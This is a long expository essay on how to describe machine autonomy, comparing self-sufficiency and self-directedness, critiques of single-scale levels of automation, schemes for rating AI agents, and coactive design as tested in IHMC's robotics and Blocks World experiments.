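Bradshaw and colleagues say that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. If a commander withdraws a drone's permission to replan its route, the drone's self-directedness falls even though the drone itself has not changed. This suggests that self-directedness belongs to the relationship between a machine and the people who control it. The University of Queensland guide treats all autonomy as relational, on the grounds that one can be autonomous only from someone or something else. *Autonomi*, a Swedish study of the concept, puts the idea in a general form, in which X is autonomous in relation to Y regarding a right or a capacity Z. This formula comes close to self-sufficiency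 when Z is a capacity and to self-directedness when Z is a right.

Not all freedom from control comes from permission, however. A drone that loses its radio link is free of its operator, although nobody decided to free it. Distance can also make outside control impractical. Commands from Earth would have reached distant spacecraft too late for urgent problems, so NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct the craft without people.

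The 2010 definition of self-directedness also includes freedom from environmental constraints, which makes the two dimensions hard to separate. If stairs stop a wheeled robot, one evaluator could call this a constraint on its freedom and rate it lower on self-directedness, while another could call it a missing capability and rate it lower on self-sufficiency. Limiting self-directedness to the decisions that people let a machine make would be cleaner. Stairs would then count only against self-sufficiency, and a drone that lost its link would not become more self-directed. This narrower meaning fits the rovers and most of the 2013 discussion, but Bradshaw and colleagues do not explicitly adopt it.

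### When competence is the reason for freedom

People usually give a machine more freedom because it has become more competent. If they always did so in exact proportion, anyone who knew a machine's self-sufficiency could work out its self-directedness, and one number would be enough. Defenders of a single scale could cite the 2013 article, in which Bradshaw and colleagues say that the main challenge for designers is to move up the diagonal of the figure, increasing a machine's capabilities while keeping the two properties in balance. If the two were always in balance, every machine would be on that diagonal.

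Self-sufficiency and self-directedness can rise together and still be different, as height and weight do in children. A doctor measures both because a child whose weight does not match her height may need treatment. Likewise, a manager most needs to find the machines whose self-sufficiency and self-directedness do not match, such as the two hospital robots.

How much freedom a machine should have also depends on factors besides competence. One is how serious a failure would be. It might make sense to give a rover more freedom in a test yard in California than on Mars, even if it drives equally well in both places. Another is responsibility, since only people answer for what a machine does. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025), in *Responsibility before freedom*, argue that nobody should grant an entity freedom of action unless it can recognize the same right in others and be subject to blame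 for violating it. They hold that autonomous machines fail this test, however well they perform. Battaglia, who draws on Kant, finds support in principle for the view that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong "regardless of how advanced the technology might be".

If either argument is right, even a weapon that never made a mistake should have little self-directedness. This strengthens the case for two dimensions, because it means that competence, at any level, doesn't determine how much freedom a machine should have. It also exposes a weakness in the figure. The weapon would be in the corner labeled under-reliance, even though its commander might be right to restrict it. The axes show what a machine can do and what people let it do, not what people should let it do, so the label is correct only if permission should follow competence.

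### Self-sufficiency needs a task

Johnson and his co-authors define the self-sufficiency axis as the degree to which a machine can perform a task by itself. Their example is a robot that navigates without help, but only in an office. The 2011 article also discusses the DARPA Urban Challenge, a Pentagon competition for driverless vehicles. The vehicles were designed to be fully autonomous on the competition course but might have been far from autonomous if sent to buy groceries. Some entrants could follow the road but not cope with traffic, and they too would be fully autonomous if the task were redefined as following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough.

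A point on the figure therefore stands for a machine doing a task in a situation. This makes the figure easy to manipulate. For example, a contractor's truck might fail on crowded roads, where the army lets it drive alone. The contractor could move it from the over-trust corner to the top right by describing its task as "driving on clear roads", without changing the truck or its orders. The choice of subtasks had a similar effect on ALFUS scores.

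The general definition of self-sufficiency, the capability to take care of oneself, is also ambiguous about time. A Roomba can clean a room alone, but someone has to empty its bin, so it is self-sufficient for an afternoon's cleaning but not for a month's. The evaluator therefore has to specify the period as well as the task.

Self-sufficiency and self-directedness remain distinct even for a single task in a single situation. What a rover can do on a particular slope of Mars may differ from what NASA lets it do there. But both properties vary with the task and situation, so two coordinates describe a whole machine no better than one number does, unless the machine has only one job.

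### Measuring the two axes

The axes in the 2013 figure have no units and run only from "low" to "high", so the 45-degree angle of the diagonal is arbitrary, as is the slope on the Pentagon's chart.

Johnson and his co-authors proposed in 2010 that existing measures correspond to the two dimensions. They matched self-directedness to the ten-level scale used by Parasuraman and his co-authors, and self-sufficiency to the roboticist Holly Yanco's measure of how much human intervention a robot requires. A remotely operated robot requires 100 percent and a museum tour guide robot 0 percent. Johnson and his co-authors noted that the percentage is very subjective except at the extremes, and that the measure assumes people intervene only when a robot cannot manage on its own.

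That assumption makes the measure unsuitable for the two-axis figure. NASA's engineers intervened partly because a failure would have been so costly, and an evaluator who counted their interventions would conclude that the rovers were incapable. Robot A in the hospital, with its 500 approvals a night, would also look incapable. The measure would leave the under-reliance corner almost empty, because it would count every closely supervised machine as needing supervision.

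In the 2012 article's experiment, 24 students each worked with four versions of a software agent. Johnson and colleagues ranked the versions in a single order from low to high autonomy, using the 1978 levels, which they had criticized a year earlier, and "neglect tolerance", the time a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. They ensured that the agent never made mistakes, to rule out failures from over-trust, and removed the simpler commands from the later versions, to discourage students from underusing it. These precautions were reasonable in a study of how burden gives way to opacity, but they excluded two of the figure's four corners and made it impossible to separate the effects of the two axes.

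An experimenter could separate self-sufficiency from self-directedness by testing a competent agent and an incompetent one, each with two groups of people. One group would have to approve the agent's decisions, and the other would let it act alone, so each of the four groups would correspond to a corner. The experimenter could measure self-sufficiency by the agent's success in trials without help, and self-directedness by the share of its decisions that need no approval. The papers from 2010 to 2013 report no such experiment, so the evidence for the four corners consists mainly of cases and argument.

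### Other accounts of autonomy

The philosopher Margaret Boden also proposed a multidimensional account, but with different dimensions. According to Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy* in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, her three dimensions are how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behavior, how far those mechanisms are self-generated rather than imposed by a designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. On her account, an agent that ranks higher on these dimensions is more autonomous.

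An ordinary thermostat would score about zero on all three of Boden's axes, although Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with an "admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness. An agent that learned and revised its own methods could score high on Boden's axes while locked in a laboratory with no permission to do anything. Boden is describing where behavior comes from, which matters to a philosopher of mind, but a commander needs to know what a machine can do and what it is allowed to do. Wheeler also describes a milder sense of autonomy, close to self-directedness, in which people cede significant control to a machine within its domain. He applies it to self-driving cars and weapons.

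A more radical objection is that machines cannot be autonomous in any sense. In *Autonomous technology* (2014), Stensson and Jansson argue that current usage ignores Kant's distinction between autonomy, "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself" (quoted in Chiodo 2022), and heteronomy, or subjection to an external law. For them, an autonomous being cannot be controlled from outside and has a right to be wrong, which it earns by being accountable and understanding the values at stake. In their view, technology cannot have these qualities. They describe six sources of confusion that reinforce one another and weaken human authority, and they want designers to state clearly what people and machines are each responsible for. Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?* (2024), similarly regards technical "autonomy" as a metaphor borrowed from human life, and holds that machines remain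 heteronomous whatever people call them.

Bradshaw and colleagues also call "autonomous system" a misnomer, but for a different reason. They argue that no person or machine is competent in every task and situation. By that standard people are not fully autonomous either, whereas Stensson and Jansson draw the line between people and machines. A surgeon and a surgical robot might make the same mistake equally often, but only the surgeon can be held responsible for it.

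The comparison with an autonomous region is also limited because a machine has no right to be wrong. A national government must typically respect a region's right to govern itself even when the region governs badly, and a patient may likewise refuse a treatment against good medical advice. A machine's self-directedness is a permission that its owner can withdraw at any time, and poor performance is a good reason to do so.

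Stensson and Jansson's objection is therefore a strong argument against the word "autonomy" but a weak one against distinguishing self-sufficiency from self-directedness. Even if engineers had called the two dimensions "capability" and "permission", NASA would still have had to decide how much of the rovers' capability to use.

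## Whether degrees of autonomy can be put in one order

Replacing the word "autonomy" with "capability" and "permission" would not restore a single scale, because ranking machines would still require combining two ratings into one. Whether the ratings can be combined depends partly on logic and partly on evidence.

### Total and partial orders

A ladder of autonomy is a total order, meaning that for any two machines on it, either one ranks above the other or they tie. When machines differ on two or more dimensions, the cautious way to compare them is by dominance. One machine dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dominance gives only a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked.

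Suppose a navy is comparing three unmanned patrol boats.

| Boat | Missions it completes without help | Decisions it may make without approval |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 30% |
| Q | 60% | 80% |
| R | 50% | 30% |

P outranks R because it completes more missions and has the same freedom. Q outranks R because it completes more missions and has more freedom. P and Q cannot be ranked against each other, because P completes more missions than Q but has less freedom.

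The navy can produce a single ranking by giving each column a weight. If missions get a weight w and decisions get the rest, P scores 30 + 60w and Q scores 80 − 20w. With equal weights, Q leads by 70 to 60. With a weight of 0.75 on missions, P leads by 75 to 65. P overtakes Q when w rises above 0.625. The navy can't find the right weight by testing the boats, because the weight depends on how much it values each column. R comes last whatever positive weights the navy picks.

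A partial order still allows some degrees of autonomy to be compared, so a critic who denies that any can be compared goes too far. The argument also does not rule out scales that measure a single dimension. The navy can rank its boats by missions completed or by freedom to decide, as long as it says which, but it cannot call either ranking the single order of autonomy.

### Seven objections from 2013

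Bradshaw and colleagues raise seven objections to levels of autonomy. They list these under what they call the myth that levels are a sound scientific basis for roadmaps, so they are criticizing the use of levels in planning as well as the scale itself. All but the objection about human-centeredness had appeared at greater length in the 2011 article by Johnson and colleagues.

The first objection is that levels treat different functions alike. Johnson and colleagues divide the 1978 list into its elements. Getting the options, selecting an action and starting it are parts of the task, while requesting options, approving an action and telling someone what happened are teamwork. The list puts all of these on one line. This is a good argument against any single scale that covers several functions. If one system selects actions and another carries them out, neither does everything the other does,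 so we can rank them only by deciding how much weight each function gets. The argument doesn't apply to a scale for one function, such as how far a machine chooses its own targets.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels encourage people to think a machine can take over a human activity without changing the rest of the work. Designers make this mistake, but they can avoid it and still use an ordinal scale.

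The objection that levels are not consistently ordinal comes closest to a refutation. It has two parts. For the first, in the 2011 version, Johnson and colleagues compare a machine that only fetches the options with one that selects among them. A machine that fetches can also filter, and if the human has no other way of knowing what the options were, it may hold more power than the machine that selects, even though fetching looks like the lower level. A route planner that shows a convoy commander three roads out of twenty, leaving out the one she would have chosen, constrains her more than a planner that picks one road and displays all twenty. This shows that the steps of the 1978 list are out of order in some cases, which a more careful list might fix.

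Rewriting cannot fix the other part of the problem. A machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness, so any single scale that claims to cover both has to rank boats such as P and Q arbitrarily.

Because autonomy depends on context, a single rating for a machine is hard to justify, but a scale can still be useful if the context is given with each rating, just as a boiling point is given for a particular altitude. Sheridan and Verplank limited their 1978 list in this way, and its title restricted the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues blame later researchers for extending the list to whole teams of people and machines. An engineer who rates one machine on one task in one setting avoids the objection, though she may need to make many ratings.

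According to both articles, levels also encourage reductive thinking, for example by presenting activity as a sequence when much of it is simultaneous. Johnson and colleagues point to level 6, where the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The human must therefore watch while the machine works and have a way to stop it, yet the original table gives the human no stop function. A designer who followed the table literally could leave out the stop button. But the general claim is about designers' habits, and neither article reports a test of whether those who use levels oversimplify more than those who don't.

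Levels of autonomy leave out teamwork. Much of what good partners do for one another is optional, such as saying that they are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues call this soft interdependence, and their impression is that it separates great teams from good ones. Two machines at the same level can differ completely in this respect. The omission makes the scale incomplete but does not prove that it ranks the things it does cover wrongly. Like the Defense Science Board's complaint about neglected interfaces, this objection bears mainly on roadmaps.

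Bradshaw and colleagues complain that levels of autonomy are not human-centered. They are responding to a 2007 survey of human-robot interaction by Goodrich and Schultz, which called the level of autonomy perhaps the most strongly human-centered use of the concept of autonomy. If that were so, they argue, designers would not need separate reminders that technology should be usable, useful, understandable and observable. This is the weakest of the seven complaints, because a measure can be useful without being human-centered. Engineers find horsepower a useful measure of engines, though it doesn't measure how well a car suits its driver.

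Finally, levels give designers little guidance. In the 2011 version, a designer can only build a system at one level, try it, build another and compare the two. This also concerns the use of levels rather than their logic, and it is the objection that evidence can settle. If levels reliably predicted operator performance, a designer could choose one before building anything.

### The replies of 2018

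The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the argument over prediction in 2018, though some of its articles appeared online in 2017 and are dated that year. David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead article, and other human factors specialists responded to it. Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argued the critics' case and proposed coactive design in place of levels.

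Kaber wanted to keep levels but describe them in much more detail. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he also listed complaints that some levels should never be used and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber's (2019) *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* proposes that researchers describe how people respond to each level in normal and abnormal conditions, including their performance, workload and situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on around them. He worked out an example with the SAE levels for cars.

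Mica Endsley, who had devised an earlier set of levels with Kaber, gave up the single rating. According to Kaber, she thought levels were useful but wanted a broader model that also included the interface and how people interact with the automation. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* sets a level for each function separately and lets it change over time as needed. Her slides list data fusion, object recognition, guidance, targeting and assignments as functions, and give five levels from fully manual to full autonomy.

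Rating each function separately meets the objection about different functions and much of the one about simultaneous activity, but it makes a single order impossible. Five functions with five levels each allow 3,125 profiles. One profile ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one, which holds for only about 15 percent of the possible pairs. Deciding which system is more autonomous in the other 85 percent requires choosing how much weight to give each function.

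Christopher Miller (2017) argues that even ratings by function are too coarse, because any set of levels cuts a continuous, multidimensional space into blocks and treats everything inside a block as the same. His counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter, which neither a single level nor separate levels for the stages of its components represent accurately. A filter might delete a known virus without asking, move likely junk to a folder where the user can find it, and leave a doubtful message in the inbox with a warning.

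Dividing a continuum into levels loses detail, but it does not by itself disrupt the order. Schools turn marks into letter grades without ranking a weaker paper above a stronger one. Miller's argument against a single order therefore depends on the claim that autonomy has several dimensions. According to Kaber, Miller also granted that levels can help isolate some causal links between features of automation and human performance.

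Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the 2000 revision, defended the approach most directly. Wickens (2017) claimed in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that his model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about design if researchers simplified it in some respects and elaborated it in others. The model predicts that as the degree of automation rises, people and machines together do better while the machine works and worse when it fails.

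Sheridan also contributed, and he was more pessimistic than the defenders. EE World quotes him as saying that making a science out of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. He thus concedes that levels give designers little guidance, but his view also gives little reason to expect another method to do much better.

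The most hostile response came from Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they dispute both reasons they find in Kaber for keeping levels, that the levels are "handy" and that nothing better is available. They argue that a model that predicts badly is not handy and that the lack of a replacement is not evidence for a theory. They also recall Price's 1985 warning that function allocation needed large quantities of data on human performance, calibrated to each new design, and that such data would probably never exist.

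According to a 2013 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines had written policies for pilots based on a strict hierarchy of automation levels. After some experience, the airlines concluded that the policies assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can select the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system independently. An aircraft with its autopilot on and its autothrottle off is neither more nor less automated than one with the settings reversed. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. This is strong evidence that some combinations used in practice can't be ranked, because the airlines had tried a strict hierarchy and had no theory to defend.

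The other, more minor example comes from a 2014 workshop on drilling automation. A chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody did. He called levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for drilling.

On the other side, Kaber cites the SAE levels for cars, which a whole industry adopted. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the standard leaves out automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving. The SAE levels also may not be meant as an order. According to *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, a blog post whose author says he lobbied for the change, the second edition of the standard added that readers should not take the numbering as an ordering.

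Jamieson and Skraaning see a dilemma in repairing the approach. Separate hierarchies for each stage or function, or levels that adapt to circumstances, fit real systems better, but the more closely a description fits one system, the less anyone can predict from it about another. With Endsley's grid, for example, a designer could describe a drone precisely, but it is very unlikely that anyone would have already tested operators on the same profile.

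Kaber responded a year later by proposing that designers use levels at the concept stage, to sketch who might do what, and coactive design during detailed design and testing. This is sensible, and it concedes a good deal to the critics, because under it designers would stop using the original levels before building a prototype.

### What 18 experiments found

The strongest evidence for levels is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues (2014). They found 18 experiments published since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation.

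They defined degree by the four stages of the 2000 revision and the levels within each stage. A system counts as more automated if it has a higher level at the same stage, automates a later stage, or both. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree and then ranked the results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from +1, for identical rankings, to −1, for reversed ones. An experiment with three conditions has three pairs, so if the rankings disagreed about one pair, tau would be (2 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. The last column gives the average tau.

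| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

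More automation went with better routine results and somewhat less work, but also with a poorer grasp of the situation and worse recovery when people had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall farthest.

The benefit to routine performance is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of situation awareness only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-tailed test. The workload result is weaker than published, because its t value of −1.28 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11, not the reported 0.056.

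The effect was larger when the automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The second correlation is very strong, but it rests on at most three of the six experiments because the others did not measure performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues conclude from it that designers should keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern. They also reject the common advice that a medium level is best, because they found no degree up to which automation brings benefits without costs. Designers can use both findings, so the claim that levels give them no help at all is too strong.

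Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the findings apply to experts doing complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used non-students as participants. In those four, the correlations between degree of automation and routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, an average of about 0.05. In their own experiment, with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, more automation improved situation awareness and made no difference to performance or workload.

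Five mixed results do not show that the trade-off disappears with expertise. Onnasch and colleagues counted every nonsignificant difference as a tie, so an experiment with too few participants to detect an effect scores zero. Small samples are a particular risk in studies of experts, who are harder to recruit than students. More importantly, only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after the automation failed, and it found no effect. The part of the lumberjack effect that predicts worse performance after a failure is therefore almost untested in people who run power stations and fly aircraft.

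### Prediction without a total order

Even if the trade-off held for everyone, it would not follow that all systems fit on one scale, as Onnasch and colleagues make clear. They describe their ordering as one of dominance, and they identify a case it cannot rank, in which one system has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. For example, one air-defense program might identify every radar track by itself but leave the response to the crew, while another helps a little with identification and suggests one response. Onnasch and colleagues say that ranking such systems would require measuring stages and levels in equal units, and they have no confidence that this can be done. None of the 18 experiments compared two systems of this kind.

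The correlations therefore describe chains of systems that dominance can already rank. Similarly, a doctor may know that a larger dose of a drug works better and does more harm without being able to say whether a large dose of it is "more medicine" than a small dose of another drug. The doctor's predictions require only comparisons between doses of the same drug.

The jump at action selection also supports the critics in one respect. If handing over the choice of action matters more than handing over the analysis, then the functions differ in kind, which is the first of the seven objections. A scale with evenly spaced numbers would then hide the step that operators most need to know about.

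Degree of automation may not determine how much harm a failure does either. According to slides that NASA hosts on the same research, transparency, which helps people see what the automation is doing, could improve their response to failures without reducing the benefits of automation. If so, failures could have very different effects in two systems with the same degree of automation, depending on their displays. Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of displays, but they warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

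### Two schemes for AI agents

The choice between a single scale and separate ratings on several dimensions has come up again with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep a single ordered scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. In the 2013 article's terms, their scale covers only self-directedness, so it can easily accommodate a capable agent that is allowed little freedom. Naming the levels after the user's role also addresses the complaint about human-centeredness about as well as a scale can.

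The objection about different functions still applies. A programming agent may edit files freely but need permission to delete a database, which makes its user an observer of one action and an approver of the other. Each type of action must then have its own level, and the agent as a whole has a profile of levels.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile that grades its autonomy, its efficacy (its power to affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and its generality (the range of tasks it can handle). A chess program that plays whole games unaided would be high on autonomy and low on generality, while a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but waits for each one would be the reverse. The scheme does not require ranking either as more of an agent, which answers the objection about inconsistent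 order. But autonomy is still a graded scale within the profile, with the same problem with functions. None of the four dimensions covers teamwork either, so an agent that keeps its user informed can have the same profile as one that works in silence.

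## Coactive design and the experiments behind it

Coactive design begins with what people and machines do for each other, which ratings of the machine alone leave out. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich, Catholijn Jonker, Birna van Riemsdijk and Maarten Sierhuis published the method in full in 2014. Five of the six worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola or at Delft University of Technology. They or their colleagues also ran the experiments that support the method.

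### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Capacity is everything a party needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, energy and time. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to reach the refrigerator, open it, recognize the right can and pick it up. Even with good software, it lacks the capacity if its battery would run out on the way, or if it needs a minute and the job allows 30 seconds.

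A party is dependent when it lacks some of the capacity an activity requires in a given situation, and independent when it lacks none. Johnson and his co-authors define interdependence as the complementary relationships through which two or more parties manage their dependencies while doing a job together. A locomotive and a freight car are interdependent when there is freight to move, because the car cannot move by itself and the locomotive cannot carry the freight. With no freight to move, the locomotive could leave without the car.

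Relying on a partner to make up for something one lacks usually creates a new need. A guide dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Adding a capable machine to a team likewise adds coordination work.

Some dependencies are required, or "hard", because the job will fail unless somebody manages them. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs a partner for a 60-pound crate. Others are opportunistic, or "soft", because the robot could manage alone but the team does better with help. Whether a dependency is hard or soft can depend on the standard of success. If a robot recognizes the right object 90% of the time, help is optional when it fetches coffee mugs but required when it fetches medicine and the hospital demands 99%. The definitions don't set this standard, so the designer has to decide what counts as competent.

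### From "who does this?" to "how do the partners support each other?"

Designers who allocate functions ask who performs each one. Johnson and his co-authors quote an older remark by the organization researchers March, Simon and Guetzkow that if the assignment problem is "taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". The assignment does not specify what the person who approves an action needs to know, or what information the machine needs from that person.

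In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues showed the difference by rewriting level 6 of the 1978 list, at which the computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. They added reporting on request, a function from level 8, and listed what the human and the computer each need from the other. Their table is paraphrased here.

| The human | What the human needs from the computer | The computer | What the computer needs from the human |
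|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for options | Whether it is working and available | Finds options | A request; the state of the environment and of the supervisor |
| Asks for a selection | The options, their ranking and the factors that affect the choice | Selects an action | A request; the human's preferences |
| Approves the action | An action to approve, the reasons for it and the computer's confidence in it | Starts the action | Approval; limits on the activity |
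| Asks for a report | The state of the action and the environment; progress so far | Reports | What to report, when, to whom and how |

A level of autonomy conveys only the first and third columns. Suppose two bomb-disposal robots both ask a soldier to approve each cut. One shows only an "approve" button. The other also shows which wire it has chosen, why, and how confident it is. Both robots have the same level of autonomy, but only the second gives the soldier information for judging whether to refuse.

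Johnson and colleagues had criticized the 1978 table for giving the human no way to stop the computer, but their own 2011 table has no row for stopping it either.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Partners who support each other must be able to understand and influence each other. Johnson and his co-authors divide this ability into three properties and illustrate them with a field study by Kristen Stubbs and two colleagues, in which a science team worked with a robot in a desert.

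Observability means that partners can see the relevant parts of each other's state and knowledge of the task, team and surroundings. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong.

Predictability means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the others to plan around them. The scientists often did not understand why the robot had made a decision, so they found its next one hard to anticipate.

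Directability means that partners can influence one another's behavior through orders, suggestions or warnings. Only the robot could perform certain actions, and the scientists had no authority over it in those situations.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A drone that streams video to a soldier who has no control over it is observable but not directable. A train on a fixed timetable is predictable to passengers who cannot see it coming or change its route.

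The properties apply to people as well as machines, because the robot may also need to observe and influence its operator. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so designers aim for enough of each property to sustain the relationships they have chosen to support.

### How designers apply the method

The method has three stages: identifying the relationships, choosing and building ways to support them, and evaluating how each choice changes the rest of the system. Designers repeat the stages as the design develops.

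To identify the relationships, the designer first breaks the job into subtasks, as in ordinary task analysis, and lists the capacities each one needs, including sensing, perception, decisions and actions. The designer then lists the possible team arrangements, each with one party as performer and the others as supporters, and uses colors to rate every party on every capacity.

| Color | Performer | Supporter |
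|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help, so the performer has to work alone |

A robot that sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug is a yellow performer, and one that cannot open a door is a red performer. A robot that can work out the shortest route faster than the person walking there is a green supporter.

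The colors help designers identify three kinds of relationship. One party may lack a capacity that another can supply, one may be unreliable where another can back it up, or both may be able to do the work and save effort by sharing it.

Designers then turn the relationships they want to support into requirements. Johnson and his co-authors take an example from T. W. Fong's 2001 Carnegie Mellon University thesis. Fong's robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one, so it was a yellow performer, and a person could make it more reliable. The requirements are that the person sees the obstacle (observability), that the person's judgment changes what the robot does (directability), and that the robot asks for help before it proceeds (predictability).

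The next stage is to choose a mechanism that meets the requirements. Fong used a handheld computer that showed the operator a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was unsure. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Other mechanisms could have met the requirements, and Johnson and his co-authors expect this stage to remain "more of an art than a science".

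Finally, designers check how the mechanism affects everything else. A robot that asked one question an hour would hardly disturb its operator, but on rocky ground it might ask one a minute. If the operator was also meant to watch a second robot, that would no longer be possible, and the designers would have to return to the table.

### A worked example: picking up a hose

The fullest example from the inventors of coactive design is the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulation of Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

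The table below reconstructs three rows of IHMC's analysis from what Johnson and his co-authors say about them. It covers only the arrangement in which the robot performs and the operator supports.

| Capacity | Robot as performer | Operator as supporter | What IHMC built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Red | Orange | A virtual hose that the operator drags onto the real one on the screen |
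| Position the hand | Yellow | Yellow | Support for either party to position the hand and for each to help the other |
| Check the grasp | Red | Orange | A movable view of the scene, because the robot's hand hides the hose from its camera |

When the robot walked, by contrast, the operator could contribute little to its balance because DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second on the connection. IHMC therefore put a large effort into making the walking software reliable.

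The team learned the table's value partly by ignoring it when they tried to automate the grasp. They recorded a successful sequence and played it back, but the robot could not check its own grasp, and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it either. After "many frustrating failures", the team had the script run one step at a time and display each action in advance. The operator could then see a mistake coming but could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

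The method still uses function allocation, though Johnson objects in later slides to current practice for relying on it. Every arrangement in the table names a performer, which is an allocation. Unlike current practice, the method has designers keep several allocations available and design the support for each.

The method still uses an ordinal scale, with four colors for the performer that run from red to green. But each rating covers one party and one capacity in one situation, so the objections to ranking whole machines hardly apply.

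### Subjective ratings and the cost of the analysis

Yellow covers both a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails half the time. Taken literally, "less than perfect" would make almost every rating yellow, since no machine or person is perfectly reliable. A contractor who wanted to avoid building an operator display could rate the robot green, and the method has no numerical threshold to prove the rating wrong.

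Tai (2021), in *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering*, a master's thesis on search and rescue, suggested further research on using categories in the table that don't depend on color and on requiring a specification for each capacity. Requiring specifications would do more to reduce subjectivity. "Recognize a casualty" could become "recognize a casualty at 20 meters in smoke, 95 times in 100", which two evaluators could test and agree on, though they would then have little use for a color. Dropping colors would mainly help readers, since people with the most common form of color blindness easily confuse red and green, and each color has a different meaning for performers and supporters.

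The number of ratings grows quickly with team size. If each of n parties can be the performer, there are n arrangements with n ratings each, so every capacity needs n² ratings. One person and one robot need 4, and a team of five needs 25. A job with 25 skills and three capacities per skill has 75 capacities, so it would need 300 ratings for the pair and 1,875 for the team of five.

Designers also have to update the ratings as they build. At first, a remote operator could not sense the hose at all. IHMC rated the operator as able to see it only after building a basic display with video.

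The analysis probably takes less work than these totals suggest, because designers can skip arrangements that nobody would use. IHMC had nine months to prepare for the competition and credited the analysis with saving time. For example, it never tried to automate recognizing the hose, because the operator could do that easily. IHMC's experience shows that people who already know the method have time to use it, but not how much time a contractor would need to learn and apply it.

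### Blocks World for Teams

The earliest experiment, the 2012 study by Johnson and colleagues with 24 students, examined the problem that coactive design is meant to solve. In a computer game called Blocks World for Teams, a student and a software agent each moved a figure around nine rooms, looking for colored blocks and delivering them to a drop zone in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in.

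Each student played once with each of four versions of the agent, which the article calls treatments:

- In treatment 1, the student ordered every action, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
- In treatment 2, single commands combined several actions, but the student still made all the decisions.
- In treatment 3, the student could ask for a color, and the agent decided which rooms to search.
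- In treatment 4, the student gave one command at the start and the agent did the rest, including choosing which block to look for.

In every treatment, the agent reported only that it had finished what it was asked to do. The experimenters deliberately left out any other support for teamwork.

As the agent did more on its own, the students found it less of a burden, but they also found it harder to know what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were significant on the Friedman test, which checks whether people rank several conditions consistently. The scores were 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness, well above the 7.8 needed for significance.

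Treatment 4 also had more coordination errors. The agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often than in the other treatments. The two players sometimes held blocks of the same color, which wasted effort because the goal never needed a color twice. Almost all of these cases were in treatment 4, where the agent chose its own blocks. Players lost five blocks in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1, but they lost only ten in all 96 games, so this is weak evidence.

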